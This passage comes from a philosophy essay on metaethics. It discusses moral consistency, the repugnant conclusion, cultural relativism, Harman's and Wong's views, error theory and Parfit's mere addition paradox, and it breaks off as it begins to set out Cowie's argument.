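1. You may not let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
2. You may buy such a suit when the money could have saved a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between the two.

An objectivist will say that at least one of these claims is false. For a simple subjectivist, they might all be true, because a person can disapprove of letting the child drown, not disapprove of buying the suit, and be unable to find any difference between the cases that they care about. The conflict returns when the person has to adopt a policy. Carlsmith observes that nobody can blame those who let nearby children drown, not blame those who buy suits, and also treat both groups alike. Even someone who says they don't mind being inconsistent can't follow such a policy, because none exists.

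Consistency in this strict sense requires little moral philosophy, though, because it is possible to treat the two groups differently. Carlsmith considers two further reasons to look for principles. The first is that some people like their values to be tidy. He finds this too weak, because a taste for order would have to be weighed against everything else they care about, such as suffering and death, and there is no reason to expect it to outweigh those concerns.

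The other reason is that inconsistent preferences can cost you money. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, you would pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to get back to A. Carlsmith used to like this argument but now doubts that it supports so strong a conclusion. Such sequences of trades are rare, and you can avoid them by picking one option and sticking to it. Breaking the circle also means giving up a preference you really cared about. You could make your preferences coherent in many different ways, and wanting to avoid losing money doesn't determine which you should choose.

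Circular preferences can conflict even when nobody is trying to take your money. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. The person prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first lottery looks better. But they also prefer grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second looks better too. Anyone who tries to apply such preferences to uncertain choices will keep running into conflicts like this.

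In his follow-up essay, *Seeing More Whole*, Carlsmith answers more positively that ethical reflection helps us understand what we are doing and who we are becoming, and take responsibility for it. On this account, the suit example is useful because it makes someone notice that a purchase is also a decision about a child, even though they might still buy the suit.

The dispute is sharpest over arguments with repellent conclusions. Suppose a life at welfare level 0 is just barely not worth living, and a life at 100 is wonderful. World A contains 5 billion people at 100. World A+ contains the same people at 101, plus a trillion lizards at 1. In World Z, all the people and lizards are at 2. A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the added lives are worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same population has higher total and average welfare, shared equally. If "better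 than" is transitive, then Z, where every life is barely worth living, is better than A. Philosophers call this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, refused to accept that World Z is better than World A. He compared such arguments to a mugging in which a philosopher jumps out of the bushes and demands your wallet. If his principles implied something terrible, he said, he would switch to other principles or refuse to extend them that far, so he could always keep World A. Carlsmith agrees that an anti-realist is free to do this, because no proof can oblige you to want the lizard world if you don't. But to keep World A at the top, Alexander has to give up at least one of the principles that together put Z above it. One reader who replied to Carlsmith thought that conflicts between values have no solution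 by default, but that people can construct ways to resolve them and are better off when they do.

Some of Carlsmith's objectivist friends told him that they accept the repugnant conclusion only because they think it is true, and would choose utopia if they were free to. They may be exaggerating the difference that objectivism makes. An objectivist can also reject a principle because its consequences are incredible, as Thomson's readers do when they side against the hospital director. But for an objectivist, a strong aversion to World Z is evidence that could be misleading, even if no amount of thought would remove it. For an idealised subjectivist, an aversion that would survive full reflection settles the matter for that person. On the subjectivist view, Alexander's refusal is justified if he would still feel the same way after working through the alternatives, but he can't know that he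 would if he stops as soon as the argument becomes uncomfortable.

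## Cultural relativism: verdicts as evidence of a society's standards

A cultural relativist would tell Scott Alexander that his aversion to World Z does not by itself settle whether that world is bad, even if the aversion would survive full reflection. On this view, the answer depends on his culture's standards, and one person's reaction is mainly evidence of what those standards are.

The observation behind this view is ancient. *Styles of Moral Relativism* retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus, in which King Darius of Persia asks some Greeks at his court how much money they would accept to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They reply that no amount would be enough. Darius then asks some Callatiae, an Indian people who eat their dead fathers, how much they would accept to burn them instead, and they cry out in horror.

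### Three claims called relativism

People use the word "relativism" for at least three claims that this story might suggest. Descriptive relativism is the claim that cultures disagree deeply and widely about morality. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral truth is relative to a culture's standards. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines normative relativism as the claim that it is wrong to pass judgment on people who have adopted a different morality, or to interfere with their practices.

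None of these claims implies the others. An objectivist can accept that moral codes differ and conclude that many cultures are mistaken. Metaethical relativism could be true even if every culture happened to have the same code. Someone who thinks that interference is wrong whatever anyone's standards are would be an objectivist about interference.

Metaethical relativism is also easy to confuse with the belief that everyone has a duty to follow their own society's code. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, notes that this belief, a common version of relativism, looks more like a form of realism. It resembles the rule that drivers should keep to whichever side local law and custom require. Under that rule, people should drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but the rule is the same in both countries. A thoroughgoing relativist has to say that even the duty to follow your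 society's code exists only relative to some culture's standards.

### Whose standards count

Suppose a Greek says that a Callatian man did wrong by eating his father. Under agent relativism, the standards of the person who acted apply, so the Greek's claim is false. Under appraiser relativism, the standards of the person making the judgment apply, so the Greek's claim is true, and so is a Callatian's denial of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes appraiser relativism as the more common view.

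Appraiser relativism, like simple subjectivism, has trouble explaining moral disagreement. If the Greek means "wrong by our standards" and the Callatian means "not wrong by ours", they don't disagree. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, offers a partial solution. A relativist who calls something wrong without specifying a morality assumes that their listeners, and the people they are judging, share their own. People who share a morality can still disagree about what it requires. If they discover that they don't share one, they should specify which morality they mean. This preserves most everyday disagreements, but it implies that people were talking past each other in the disagreements that first made relativism attractive, such as the one at Darius's court.

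### The argument from diversity

The simplest argument for relativism has one premise:

1. The Greeks believe that eating the dead is wrong, and the Callatiae believe that it is right.
2. Therefore eating the dead is wrong for the Greeks and right for the Callatiae, and there is no further truth about it.

The premise concerns what people believe, and the conclusion concerns what is true. Cultures have also disagreed about whether the earth moves, but nobody infers that it moves only in some countries. Relativists therefore need a reason to think that moral disagreements are different, and they usually offer an inference to the best explanation:

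1. Cultures disagree deeply about morality.
2. Some of these disagreements would remain even if both sides knew all the nonmoral facts and reasoned well.
3. The best explanation of such disagreements is that the two sides have different basic standards and that neither is missing an independent truth.
4. Therefore there are probably no moral truths that are independent of everyone's standards.

This is a much better argument, but its conclusion falls short of relativism. Mackie argued similarly that moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life, and he concluded that no moral claim is true. A relativist has to add that some moral claims are true and that cultures, not individuals, supply the standards that make them true. Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, supports the first of these claims by comparing morality with motion. Nothing moves except relative to some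 background, but people who have never realized this still say true things about what is moving. Similarly, he thinks, people who mistakenly suppose that morality is absolute can still say true things about what is wrong, relative to the morality they have in mind.

Objectivists mostly attack premise 2. People who share a value may apply it in different circumstances or combine it with different factual beliefs. The Greeks and the Callatiae both seem to have wanted to honor their fathers, and may have disagreed only about how to do so, perhaps because they had different beliefs about what happens after death. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) gives the relativist's reply that such explanations don't work for disagreements about eating animals, the moral status of a fetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for a hundred others. Harman's example comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt's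 study of the Hopi in the American Southwest. A typical middle-class American accepts a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. Judging by Brandt's description, a typical Hopi did not accept a demand that strong, and Harman sees no sign that ignorance or bad reasoning was responsible.

Wong's examples are persuasive evidence of deep disagreement but weaker evidence for *cultural* relativism. Neighbors who grew up in the same town disagree about the moral status of fetuses and about eating animals. If such disagreements show that moral truth is relative, it may be relative to groups much smaller than a culture.

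Donald Davidson, a philosopher of language, thought that premise 1 could not be true. If we translated a foreign word as "tree" and then found that its users seemed to have mostly false beliefs about trees, we would do better to conclude that the word means something else. If the same applies to "wrong", people who seemed to disagree with us in almost every case about which acts are wrong would not be talking about wrongness. Relativists can answer that "wrong" is more like "amusing". We wouldn't suspect a bad translation merely because foreigners found different jokes amusing.

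Another objection is that philosophers disagree about relativism itself, apparently just as stubbornly as people disagree about morality. If lasting disagreement shows that there is no independent truth about morality, it should show the same about relativism. A relativist can accept that relativism is true only within some frameworks, but this gives everyone else little reason to believe it. Alternatively, the relativist can argue that metaethical disputes are easier to resolve than moral ones, but the long history of metaethics gives little support for this claim.

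### The argument from tolerance

Many people like relativism because they think it supports tolerance. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Moral truth is relative to a culture's standards.
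2. So no culture's standards are truer than any other's.
3. Therefore nobody ought to interfere with another culture's practices.

The conclusion is a moral claim that applies to everybody. But if premise 1 is true, the conclusion is true only relative to cultures whose standards require tolerance. A culture that admires conquest would do nothing wrong, by its own standards, if it invaded a tolerant neighbor. A relativist who insists that the invaders ought to stop, whatever their standards, has made an exception for tolerance and needs to explain why the wrongness of slavery isn't also an exception.

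In 1984 Wong proposed a better argument for tolerance, which combines relativism with the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. For example, our society might recognize a right to free speech while another restricts its press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, our justification for interfering might rest on values that have authority only for us, in which case logic and evidence would give the other society no reason to accept it. Relativism therefore increases the number of cases in which the principle rules out interference. But the argument gives a society that rejects the principle no reason to be tolerant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists have found some correlation between accepting relativism and being tolerant, but people may be wrong to infer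 tolerance from relativism.

### Reformers and people with two cultures

The best-known objection to cultural relativism concerns people who want to change their society. Take an abolitionist in a society that practices slavery:

1. If cultural relativism is true, what she says about slavery is true only if it agrees with her society's standards.
2. Her society's standards permit slavery.
3. So if cultural relativism is true, she is mistaken when she says that slavery is wrong.
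4. She is not mistaken.
5. Therefore cultural relativism is false.

A relativist can often reject premise 2 by distinguishing a society's fundamental standards from what its members think those standards imply. Opponents of slavery in the United States before the Civil War could appeal to values that their fellow citizens already held. On this account, the abolitionists were right all along because the slaveholders had misunderstood their own code. This also allows relativists to describe abolition as progress. But if a society's most fundamental standards rank people by birth, its reformers have no such values to appeal to. The relativist then has to say that the reformers are mistaken and become right only once they persuade enough people to change the standards.

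Relativists could say instead that a society's true standards are those its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. Many reformers could then be right even when most of their society disagrees with them. But relativists would have to explain why only members count. If the standards have authority because reasonable people would accept them, it seems arbitrary to ignore reasonable people in other societies. Once everyone counts, the standards no longer belong to a particular culture.

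A society's standards are also hard to identify when its members disagree. Medieval samurai supposedly tested new swords by trying to cut through a passer-by with one blow. Writers have used the story to suggest that what was right for a samurai is not right for us. Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams reply that this assumes the rest of medieval Japan approved, which the passers-by almost certainly did not. Nobody attributes "mafia moral culture" to the mafia's victims. If relativists infer a society's standards from its practices, they let its most powerful members decide what is right.

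Many people also belong to more than one culture, and the standards of those cultures can conflict. Someone's religion might forbid abortion while the standards of their nation permit it. Harman mentions Antigone, in the Greek tragedy, who has to choose between obeying the king's order to leave her brother unburied and doing her duty to the gods and her family. If she accepts both moralities, he thinks, "She ought to bury him" and "She ought not to bury him" can both be true, each relative to one of them. That avoids a contradiction but doesn't tell Antigone what to do. She could decide which morality matters more to her, but if her decision determines what is right, the theory has become a kind of subjectivism.

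### Judging other societies

Agent relativists can't condemn a massacre if the killers' culture approved of it. Appraiser relativists can, since they judge by their own standards, but they have to concede that the killers would speak just as truly in defending it. Many people find this intolerable in the case of the Holocaust. A relativist can reply that these people are assuming objectivism. The objectivist's better response is that we are more certain that the Holocaust was wrong, whatever the Nazis thought, than we are of any premise in the argument from diversity.

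Appraiser relativists also have trouble explaining how one society learns from another. People sometimes come to think that a foreign value is better than their own. If their own standards determine whether this judgment is correct, they can be right only if they already hold some deeper standard that favors the foreign value.

Bernard Williams, who rejected both objectivism and the usual forms of relativism, thought that whether we should judge another society's outlook depends on how distant it is from ours. If we could really adopt the outlook, he thought, we need to evaluate it. But we could not adopt the outlook of a medieval samurai without losing our grip on reality, so he considered it inappropriate to call that outlook just or unjust. This is good advice about when moral criticism is useful, but it is less clear why being unable to live like a samurai should stop us from thinking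 that samurai treated passers-by unjustly.

### Harman: morality as tacit agreement

Harman's relativism starts from a view about whom moral demands apply to:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because of ignorance, bad reasoning, or a nonmoral defect such as confusion.
2. Some people, though subject to other moral demands, reject a demand that applies to the rest of us, and none of those failings explains why.
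3. No deeper moral demand that applies to both them and us accounts for the difference.
4. Therefore different people can be subject to different moral demands at the most basic level.

Harman defends premise 1 by contrasting morality with law. A law can apply to you even if you have no reason to obey it, but he thinks a moral demand always gives you a compelling reason to comply. He also thinks you have such a reason only if good reasoning from your own starting point would lead you to comply. His examples for premise 2 include professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain, so he does not treat whole cultures as the relevant groups.

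This limits what we can say in odd ways. In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky discusses an employee of Murder, Incorporated who has orders to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt and cares nothing for people outside the gang. Harman would let us call the employee a loathsome criminal and send the police after him. But he thinks it misuses language to say that the man *ought not* to kill Ortcutt, because that implies he has a reason not to. Lomasky replies that saying this to the killer is pointless but not a misuse of language. It would make sense to say "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" to a conscientious friend who wonders whether the killer should keep his promise to the gang. Lomasky seems right about the language, so premise 1 needs some other support.

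In *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, Harman (1983) also gives an account of where shared moralities come from. He says that all of morality consists of conventions, and borrows an example from Hume. Two people rowing a boat adjust to each other, without discussing it, until they row at the same rate, usually somewhere between the rates they would each prefer. On his account, people with different powers and resources reach their moral principles in a similar way. Harman adds that following the accepted principles of justice isn't enough to make an institution just, since people can use some of their principles to criticize others. This gives his view the same partial answer to the reformer.

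Most people think that a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others. Foot's view that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help would account for this verdict, and Harman uses his relativist theory to try to explain why the first duty is stricter. On his account, everyone, rich or poor, gains from a strong rule against harm. A strong rule requiring help would mostly benefit the poor and weak and burden the rich and strong, who therefore agreed only to a weaker one.

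Lomasky doubts that bargaining would produce these rules. Infants are in a terrible bargaining position, yet we count killing them as a serious harm. The doctor example is also awkward for Harman. Rich and poor people are about equally likely to suffer organ failure, so they should find it easier to agree about redistributing organs than about redistributing income.

Lomasky (1980) raises a more interesting problem in a later reply, *Relativism and Rights*. Suppose you learn that you consider harming worse than not helping only because the rich refused to accept anything more demanding. You would probably become less confident that harming really is worse. This works like a debunking argument, and Harman answers that it assumes relativism is false, since a relativist has no reason to discount a belief for being a compromise. Lomasky agrees that it does, but points out that Harman was supposed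 to be explaining our intuitions, and one of them is that a principle loses authority when we discover that the strong imposed it on the weak.

### Wong: many adequate moralities

Wong is a relativist who thinks that some moralities are inadequate. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (Wong 2023), he argues that human cultures developed moralities to regulate cooperation between people and to help each person's motives fit together. On his view, a morality that serves these purposes poorly is not true, however many people accept it. For instance, since people are fairly self-interested and still need to cooperate, any adequate morality will include some norm of returning good for good.

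These limits leave room for more than one morality. Some traditions put relationships and community first, and others put individual rights and autonomy first. Wong thinks both can serve morality's purpose, and that neither has to be a mistaken version of the other. He supports this with an experience he calls moral ambivalence, in which you disagree with someone but find their position so reasonable that you become less sure yours is uniquely right.

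Wong can therefore say that some reformers were right before anyone agreed with them. If a code allows warriors to cut down strangers to test their swords, critics can object that the code fails to support cooperation, even if its fundamental standards permit the practice. Wong can also argue for more than leaving other cultures alone, because he thinks that serious disagreement is inevitable and that every adequate morality therefore has to include a value of accommodation. This involves learning from opponents and compromising with them, as well as living peacefully beside them.

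These advantages come from the non-relativist part of Wong's theory. What human beings need from a morality doesn't depend on any culture's opinion, so an objectivist can accept all of Wong's limits. The objectivist could also say that any practice within those limits is objectively permissible. Wong's view differs from this only if a claim such as "Polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one adequate morality and false relative to another.

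### The violinist in two societies

If cultural relativism is correct, your verdict on the violinist is evidence about your society's code, just as a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong is evidence about the grammar of their language. Other people's verdicts are the same kind of evidence, so a relativist can treat a survey as a direct measurement of the code. If nine out of ten members of your society say that you must stay connected, and you find this outrageous, you may have learned only that your view is unusual there. A survey is of little use to a simple subjectivist who wants to know their own attitudes, and an objectivist will trust one only if they think the respondents can detect moral truths.

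A survey is better evidence of what people accept than of what their fundamental standards imply. To defend the abolitionist, relativists say that the two can differ. If so, one person who has thought hard about a society's code may understand it better than the majority, as a good judge may understand the law better than most citizens. It also matters who is asked, since a survey of samurai would not have revealed what passers-by thought about sword-testing.

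Suppose the most basic standards of one society, Northland, give each person control over their own body, while those of another, Southland, allow anyone whose life is in danger to use a healthy person's body until the danger has passed. After thinking carefully about Thomson's story, Northlanders conclude that you would do the violinist no injustice by unplugging yourself, and Southlanders conclude that you would. An objectivist will say that one group is wrong. A relativist can say that both are right, and that Thomson's argument is valid in both countries but has a false premise in Southland, where the hospital director is correct.

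Now suppose that the music lovers of Southland kidnap a visiting Northlander. Whether it is true that she may unplug herself depends on which kind of relativism is correct:

| Who says "She may unplug herself" | Agent relativism | Appraiser relativism |
|---|---|---|
| The Northlander | True | True |
| A Southland doctor | True | False |

Agent relativists give both speakers the same answer, provided she remains a Northlander while abroad. For appraiser relativists, the question has no single answer, because each side can judge only by its own code. Harman would say that the director misuses language if he tells her she ought to stay, since she doesn't accept his morality, though this wouldn't prevent him from locking the ward.

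Real societies seem to differ in this way too. *Culturally Variant Intuitions*, a blog discussion among philosophers, mentions evidence that people in East Asia and the West react differently to a case like Foot's, in which a magistrate has to deal with a mob. One participant found it unclear how anyone could build a theory of rightness on data that include both a judgment and its denial, but a relativist can build two theories, one for each moral code.

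### Conflicts and gaps within a code

A society can still learn from a thought experiment that its standards conflict. Suppose Northlanders believe that nobody may use another person's body to keep someone alive without consent. They also draft young men into the army to protect everyone else. After reading about the violinist, some of them notice that conscription uses these men's bodies to keep other people alive, whether or not the men consent. They have to qualify the principle or give up conscription. They can choose by asking which standard is more central to their way of life, without supposing that any code is correct for everyone.

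The political philosopher Michael Walzer recommends this kind of criticism. He thinks critics do best when they interpret values their society already shares and show where it fails to live up to them. In his later work, Rawls similarly started from ideas he found in the public culture of democracies, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. One contributor to the blog discussion reads Rawls as trying to harmonize the judgments of people inside those democracies, without claiming that outsiders should give those judgments any weight. Neither approach requires metaethical relativism, and Walzer also believes in a minimal morality that all societies share.

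A society's moral code may not cover the case in a thought experiment. No society has needed a rule about people-seeds that take root in carpets, and few have needed one about people kidnapped to serve as kidney donors. A relativist can try to extend the society's fundamental standards to the new case, as lawyers extend precedents. If two extensions fit those standards equally well but give different answers, there is no fact, relative to that culture, about what you may do. On Harman's account, such gaps should be common, because people can't have bargained, even tacitly, over situations that never arise.

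People asked about such a case will usually give an answer anyway. Their verdicts can't be evidence of a standard that doesn't exist yet, and a large majority in a survey might show only that most people extended the code in the same direction. But if they discuss the case, come to agree, and begin to hold one another to the answer, their society will then have a standard for it. The verdict would then be true relative to their culture, although it wasn't true when they first gave it.

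## Error theory: what cases can show if no moral claim is true

Error theorists, unlike cultural relativists, think a society that agrees on a new rule about people-seeds has created only a rule, not a moral truth.

Error theory combines a claim about language with a claim about the world:

1. When people call an act wrong, they mean to describe it as having a special kind of property, usually one that gives everybody a reason not to do it.
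2. Nothing has a property of that kind.

Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn't play along*, explains why error theory needs both parts. A football crowd shouting "Boo!" makes no mistake, because it isn't trying to state a fact. Error theorists think "Stealing is wrong" is more like "There is a dragon on my doorstep", a failed attempt to describe the world.

Error theorists reject sentences that credit something with a moral property, but not every sentence that contains a moral word. Similarly, "There are no dragons" and "Either there are dragons or the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" are both true, though dragons don't exist.

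### The argument from queerness

Mackie argued for this view partly from moral diversity, but his best-known argument is that moral properties would be too strange, or "queer", to exist. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, sets out the usual reading, with moral obligations as the example:

1. It is part of the meaning of "moral obligation" that it refers to something objectively prescriptive.
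2. So if there are any moral obligations, they are objectively prescriptive.
3. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
4. Therefore there are no moral obligations.

An "objectively prescriptive" command is meant to apply whatever the listener wants. Philosophers call such commands categorical. "Don't murder children" is one, because it is meant to apply even to someone who enjoys murdering children. "Go to bed now" usually isn't, because it is advice that applies only if the listener wants a good night's sleep.

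Mackie objected to categorical requirements that hold independently of every human practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he accepted categorical rules that people have made, such as the rules of chess, which apply to players whatever they want. He even accepted that a stranger's agony can give you a reason to help when you have no wish to, but he thought all such reasons exist only within practices that human beings have set up. If a practice-independent requirement applied in the violinist's case, the violinist's need would itself demand that you stay, or your ownership of your body would itself forbid the kidnapping, even if no human being had ever thought so.

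Mackie also argued that we would need a special faculty to detect such requirements. This point adds little, since we would need one only if the requirements were themselves unusual.

Richard Joyce, who is an error theorist himself, puts the argument in terms of reasons. On the account of his view in Svoboda (2015), *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, it comes to this:

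1. If an act is morally wrong, people have a reason not to do it that would hold whatever they wanted.
2. No reason holds whatever a person wants.
3. Therefore no act is morally wrong.

Joyce can agree with Street that nothing her ideally coherent Caligula cares about gives him a reason to stop torturing children. But Joyce thinks calling the torture wrong implies that Caligula has a reason to stop, so the claim that it is wrong can't be true.

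Jonas Olson's version concerns a relation he calls favoring. If a moral claim is true, some fact favors acting in a certain way, as the violinist's need might favor staying. This favoring doesn't depend on anyone's desires or on the rules of any practice, and nobody can explain it in other terms. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, presents the argument in two stages, which together run:

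1. Moral facts entail that some facts favor certain actions in this irreducible way.
2. Irreducible favoring is queer.
3. If moral facts entail something queer, they are queer themselves.
4. If moral facts are queer, they do not exist.
5. Therefore moral facts do not exist.

Olson thinks nobody can argue for premise 2, because it is "metaphysical bedrock". You either find the relation suspicious or you don't. He finds it equally suspicious when a fact is said to favor a belief, so his error theory covers reasons for belief as well.

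All three versions rest on two claims, that morality is committed to something and that this thing is too strange to accept. Non-naturalists such as Enoch accept the first claim but deny that strangeness is a good reason for disbelief. They have a point, since plenty of real things are strange, and an argument that rests on a feeling of suspicion can do little to persuade people who don't share it. The argument is stronger when combined with Street's, because we have little reason to accept a strange fact that also plays no part in explaining why we believe in it.

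Naturalists, subjectivists and relativists instead deny that moral claims carry this commitment. The dispute is then about how wrong people can be about a thing while still talking about it. Biologists who corrected the belief that whales were fish still thought whales existed, whereas chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, did not exist. If wrongness is like whales, we can stop believing that it binds everyone regardless of what they want and still call acts wrong.

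Berker thinks this was Mackie's own view. By his count, Mackie writes 46 times in the famous chapter that there are no *objective* values, and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie also called himself a subjectivist and defended a theory of right and wrong in the second half of the book. That defense is bizarre on the standard reading, and Gilbert Harman joked that it was as if Mackie had shown that God does not exist and then asked whether He is wise and loving. Berker concludes that Mackie believed in moral values but thought that people create them. His evidence is strong, but later error theorists do hold the more radical view, so it needs an answer even if Mackie didn't hold it.

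### If nothing is wrong, is everything permitted?

Suppose an error theorist says it is not true that unplugging yourself from the violinist is wrong. This sounds like permission to leave, but the reasoning behind it leads to a contradiction:

1. No moral claim is true.
2. So it is not true that unplugging yourself is wrong.
3. So unplugging yourself is not wrong.
4. An act is permissible if and only if it is not wrong.
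5. So unplugging yourself is permissible.
6. But "Unplugging yourself is permissible" is a moral claim, so by line 1 it is not true.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to reject line 4. If nobody had invented chess, no move would be illegal, but no move would be legal either, because there would be no rules to allow it. An error theorist can say the same about morality. On this view, line 4 is itself a very abstract moral claim and is no truer than the others.

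The other way, already mentioned, is to hold that "wrong" and "permissible" share a false presupposition, so moral claims are neither true nor false. This blocks the step from line 2 to line 3. Similarly, "The dragon on my doorstep is asleep" isn't true, but it doesn't follow that the dragon is awake, since both descriptions presuppose that there is a dragon.

Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, argue that the derivation must be flawed because it would refute too much. Most people who hear about spiritual purity can sensibly deny that it exists. But by parallel reasoning, whatever isn't spiritually pure would have to be spiritually impure, so it would be impossible to reject the whole idea.

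Christine Tiefensee raises a related problem about the meaning of "ought". On a standard theory in linguistics, moral words rely on a ranking of possible worlds, and an act is wrong if it happens in none of the best ones. *Formulating moral error theory* simplifies her challenge to a dilemma. If the ranking treats all worlds as equally good, everything is permissible. If it doesn't, some act is wrong. Either way, some moral claim is true. An error theorist can answer that speakers presuppose a correct moral ranking and that there isn't one, which is different from there being one on which all worlds tie. Tiefensee and Gregory Wheeler also deny that the comparison with spiritual purity works. Streumer and Wodak (2023) reply in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* that the link between "not wrong" and "permissible" is much more contentious than people assume.

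The example of spiritual purity seems decisive against the idea that error theory is incoherent, because we should be able to reject a whole family of concepts without applying any of them. But error theorists who tell the hospital director that he is mistaken to think you must stay must also tell Thomson that she is mistaken to think you may go. On their view, Thomson's argument is valid, but its first premise, that the violinist has a right to life, is false because nobody has any moral rights.

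### Being surer of a verdict than of a theory

Many people reject error theory simply because some acts are so obviously wrong. Philosophers call this a Moorean reply, after G. E. Moore, who answered skeptics about the external world by holding up his hands. Sampson's example is:

1. If it is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides, then at least one moral claim is true.
2. It is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides.
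3. Therefore at least one moral claim is true, and error theory is false.

Sampson describes this as an invitation to compare premises, though it may look like a refusal to argue. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, because a moving thing would have to cross infinitely many stretches of space and nothing can complete infinitely many tasks. Few of us could say exactly where he goes wrong, but we are right to be surer that cars move than that all his premises are true. Sampson thinks we should likewise be surer of premise 2 than of Olson's claims about irreducible favoring, which many philosophers reject even after studying them carefully.

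Premise 2 is a verdict about an imagined case. The scenario takes only a few words, but otherwise the argument has the same structure as Thomson's, with a metaethical theory as its target. It also leaves the same sort of choice about what to revise. Consider three beliefs:

- It is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light.
- If an act is wrong, people have a reason not to do it that would hold whatever they wanted.
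- There are no such reasons.

These three beliefs are jointly inconsistent, though any two of them are consistent. Sampson's comparison supports keeping the first but doesn't show which of the other two to give up. Someone who gives up the third will probably become a non-naturalist, while someone who gives up the second can be a subjectivist or a relativist. So even if the Moorean reply defeats error theory, it doesn't specifically support objectivism.

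Error theorists usually respond by explaining why the verdict would seem obvious even if it weren't true. Wouter Kalf suggests that people prefer views that are familiar and comforting. Bart Streumer rejects every claim about what anyone has reason to do or believe. He thinks nobody can believe a theory that general, so its rivals are bound to seem more credible. Olson, like Street, appeals to evolution. He adds that moral talk helped to enforce useful habits, and that our distress at seeing others suffer makes us believe that harming them is wrong.

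Sampson answers that philosophers are deadlocked over whether objectivists may use Enoch's reply to Street, so Olson's explanation is too uncertain to overturn a verdict that nearly everyone shares. He adds a second example, not about suffering. Your vivid memory of having toast for breakfast is a reason to believe that you had toast. If that is true, Olson's and Streumer's theories are false. But the example does not count against an error theorist who rejects only moral claims.

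The comparison with Zeno is a little too favorable to the Moorean. We believe that cars move largely because moving cars cause us to see them move. Non-naturalists have no similar explanation of how the wrongness of burning someone leads us to believe that it is wrong. Even so, the Moorean reply means that error theorists can't rely on a sense that moral facts would be strange, because that isn't enough to outweigh the verdict about burning. They have to explain why we would reach that verdict even if it were false.

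In *A Distinction Without a Difference?*, Lillehammer considers someone who is unsure whether to speak out at a meeting and gets advice from a friend who understands the situation better. Lillehammer thinks it is obvious that such advice can be good and that ignoring it can be foolish, even if we don't know whether the person should speak. But if every moral claim is mistaken, no moral advice is better founded than any other. He concludes that the only plausible error theories are about part of morality, such as unconditional obligations. An error theorist could reply that the friend's advice is good because it serves what the person cares about. That would explain why much real advice is good, but it wouldn't account for advice to someone wondering whether to care about something else.

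### The mere addition paradox

Another way to defend error theory is to admit that it has incredible consequences but argue that every other view does too. Cowie (2023) does this in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*. Most of the paradoxes he uses derive from one that Derek Parfit discovered, which compares three populations, like the argument about the lizards. As before, any life with a welfare level above 0 is worth living.

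| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 100 at 10, plus another 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Three verdicts seem reasonable:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The original people are exactly as well off as before, and the extra people are glad to be alive.
2. A+ is worse than B. The same number of people have more welfare in total and on average in B, and they share it equally.
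3. B is worse than A. Everyone in B has a lower quality of life than anyone in A, and a larger population doesn't make up for that.

If A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ should be worse than A. But that contradicts the first verdict.

Some people are willing to say that B is as good as A, since 8 is not much less than 10. But they can repeat the procedure, each time adding as many people again at 40 percent of the current level and then giving everybody 80 percent of it. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people at a level just above 1. Anyone who accepts the first two verdicts at every round has to accept the repugnant conclusion that this population, with lives barely worth living, is no worse than A.

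| What you give up | What you have to accept |
|---|---|
| Verdict 1 | Adding people who are glad to be alive, at no cost to anyone, can make things worse |
| Verdict 2 | It is no improvement if 100 badly off people gain 4 each and 100 well-off people lose 2 each |
| Verdict 3 | B is no worse than A, and after enough rounds neither is a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living |
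| The assumption that "worse than" is transitive | A+ can be worse than B, and B worse than A, although A+ is not worse than A |

Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory that avoids all such results. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved that several sets of much weaker conditions are also inconsistent. The conditions in one proof that Cowie uses as an example include this one: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the population with higher welfare is better. Larry Temkin found a similar problem about pain. A day of torture seems less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts many times longer, which in turn seems less bad than a pain that is milder and longer still. After enough steps, a day of torture turns out to be less bad than a mosquito bite that itches for long enough.

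Cowie thinks trolley cases lead to the same predicament. Frances Kamm's principle, roughly, permits killing a few people when their deaths are the other side of the act that saves more people, but not when their deaths are only a causal means to saving them. This fits most people's verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. Shelly Kagan doubts that the distinction matters morally, and compares a principle based on it to one based on whether the day is Wednesday or Sunday. Cowie concludes that we must accept either that an apparently trivial distinction matters a great deal or that we should push the man.

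### What Cowie concludes and how Kahn replies

Cowie's argument is roughly this:

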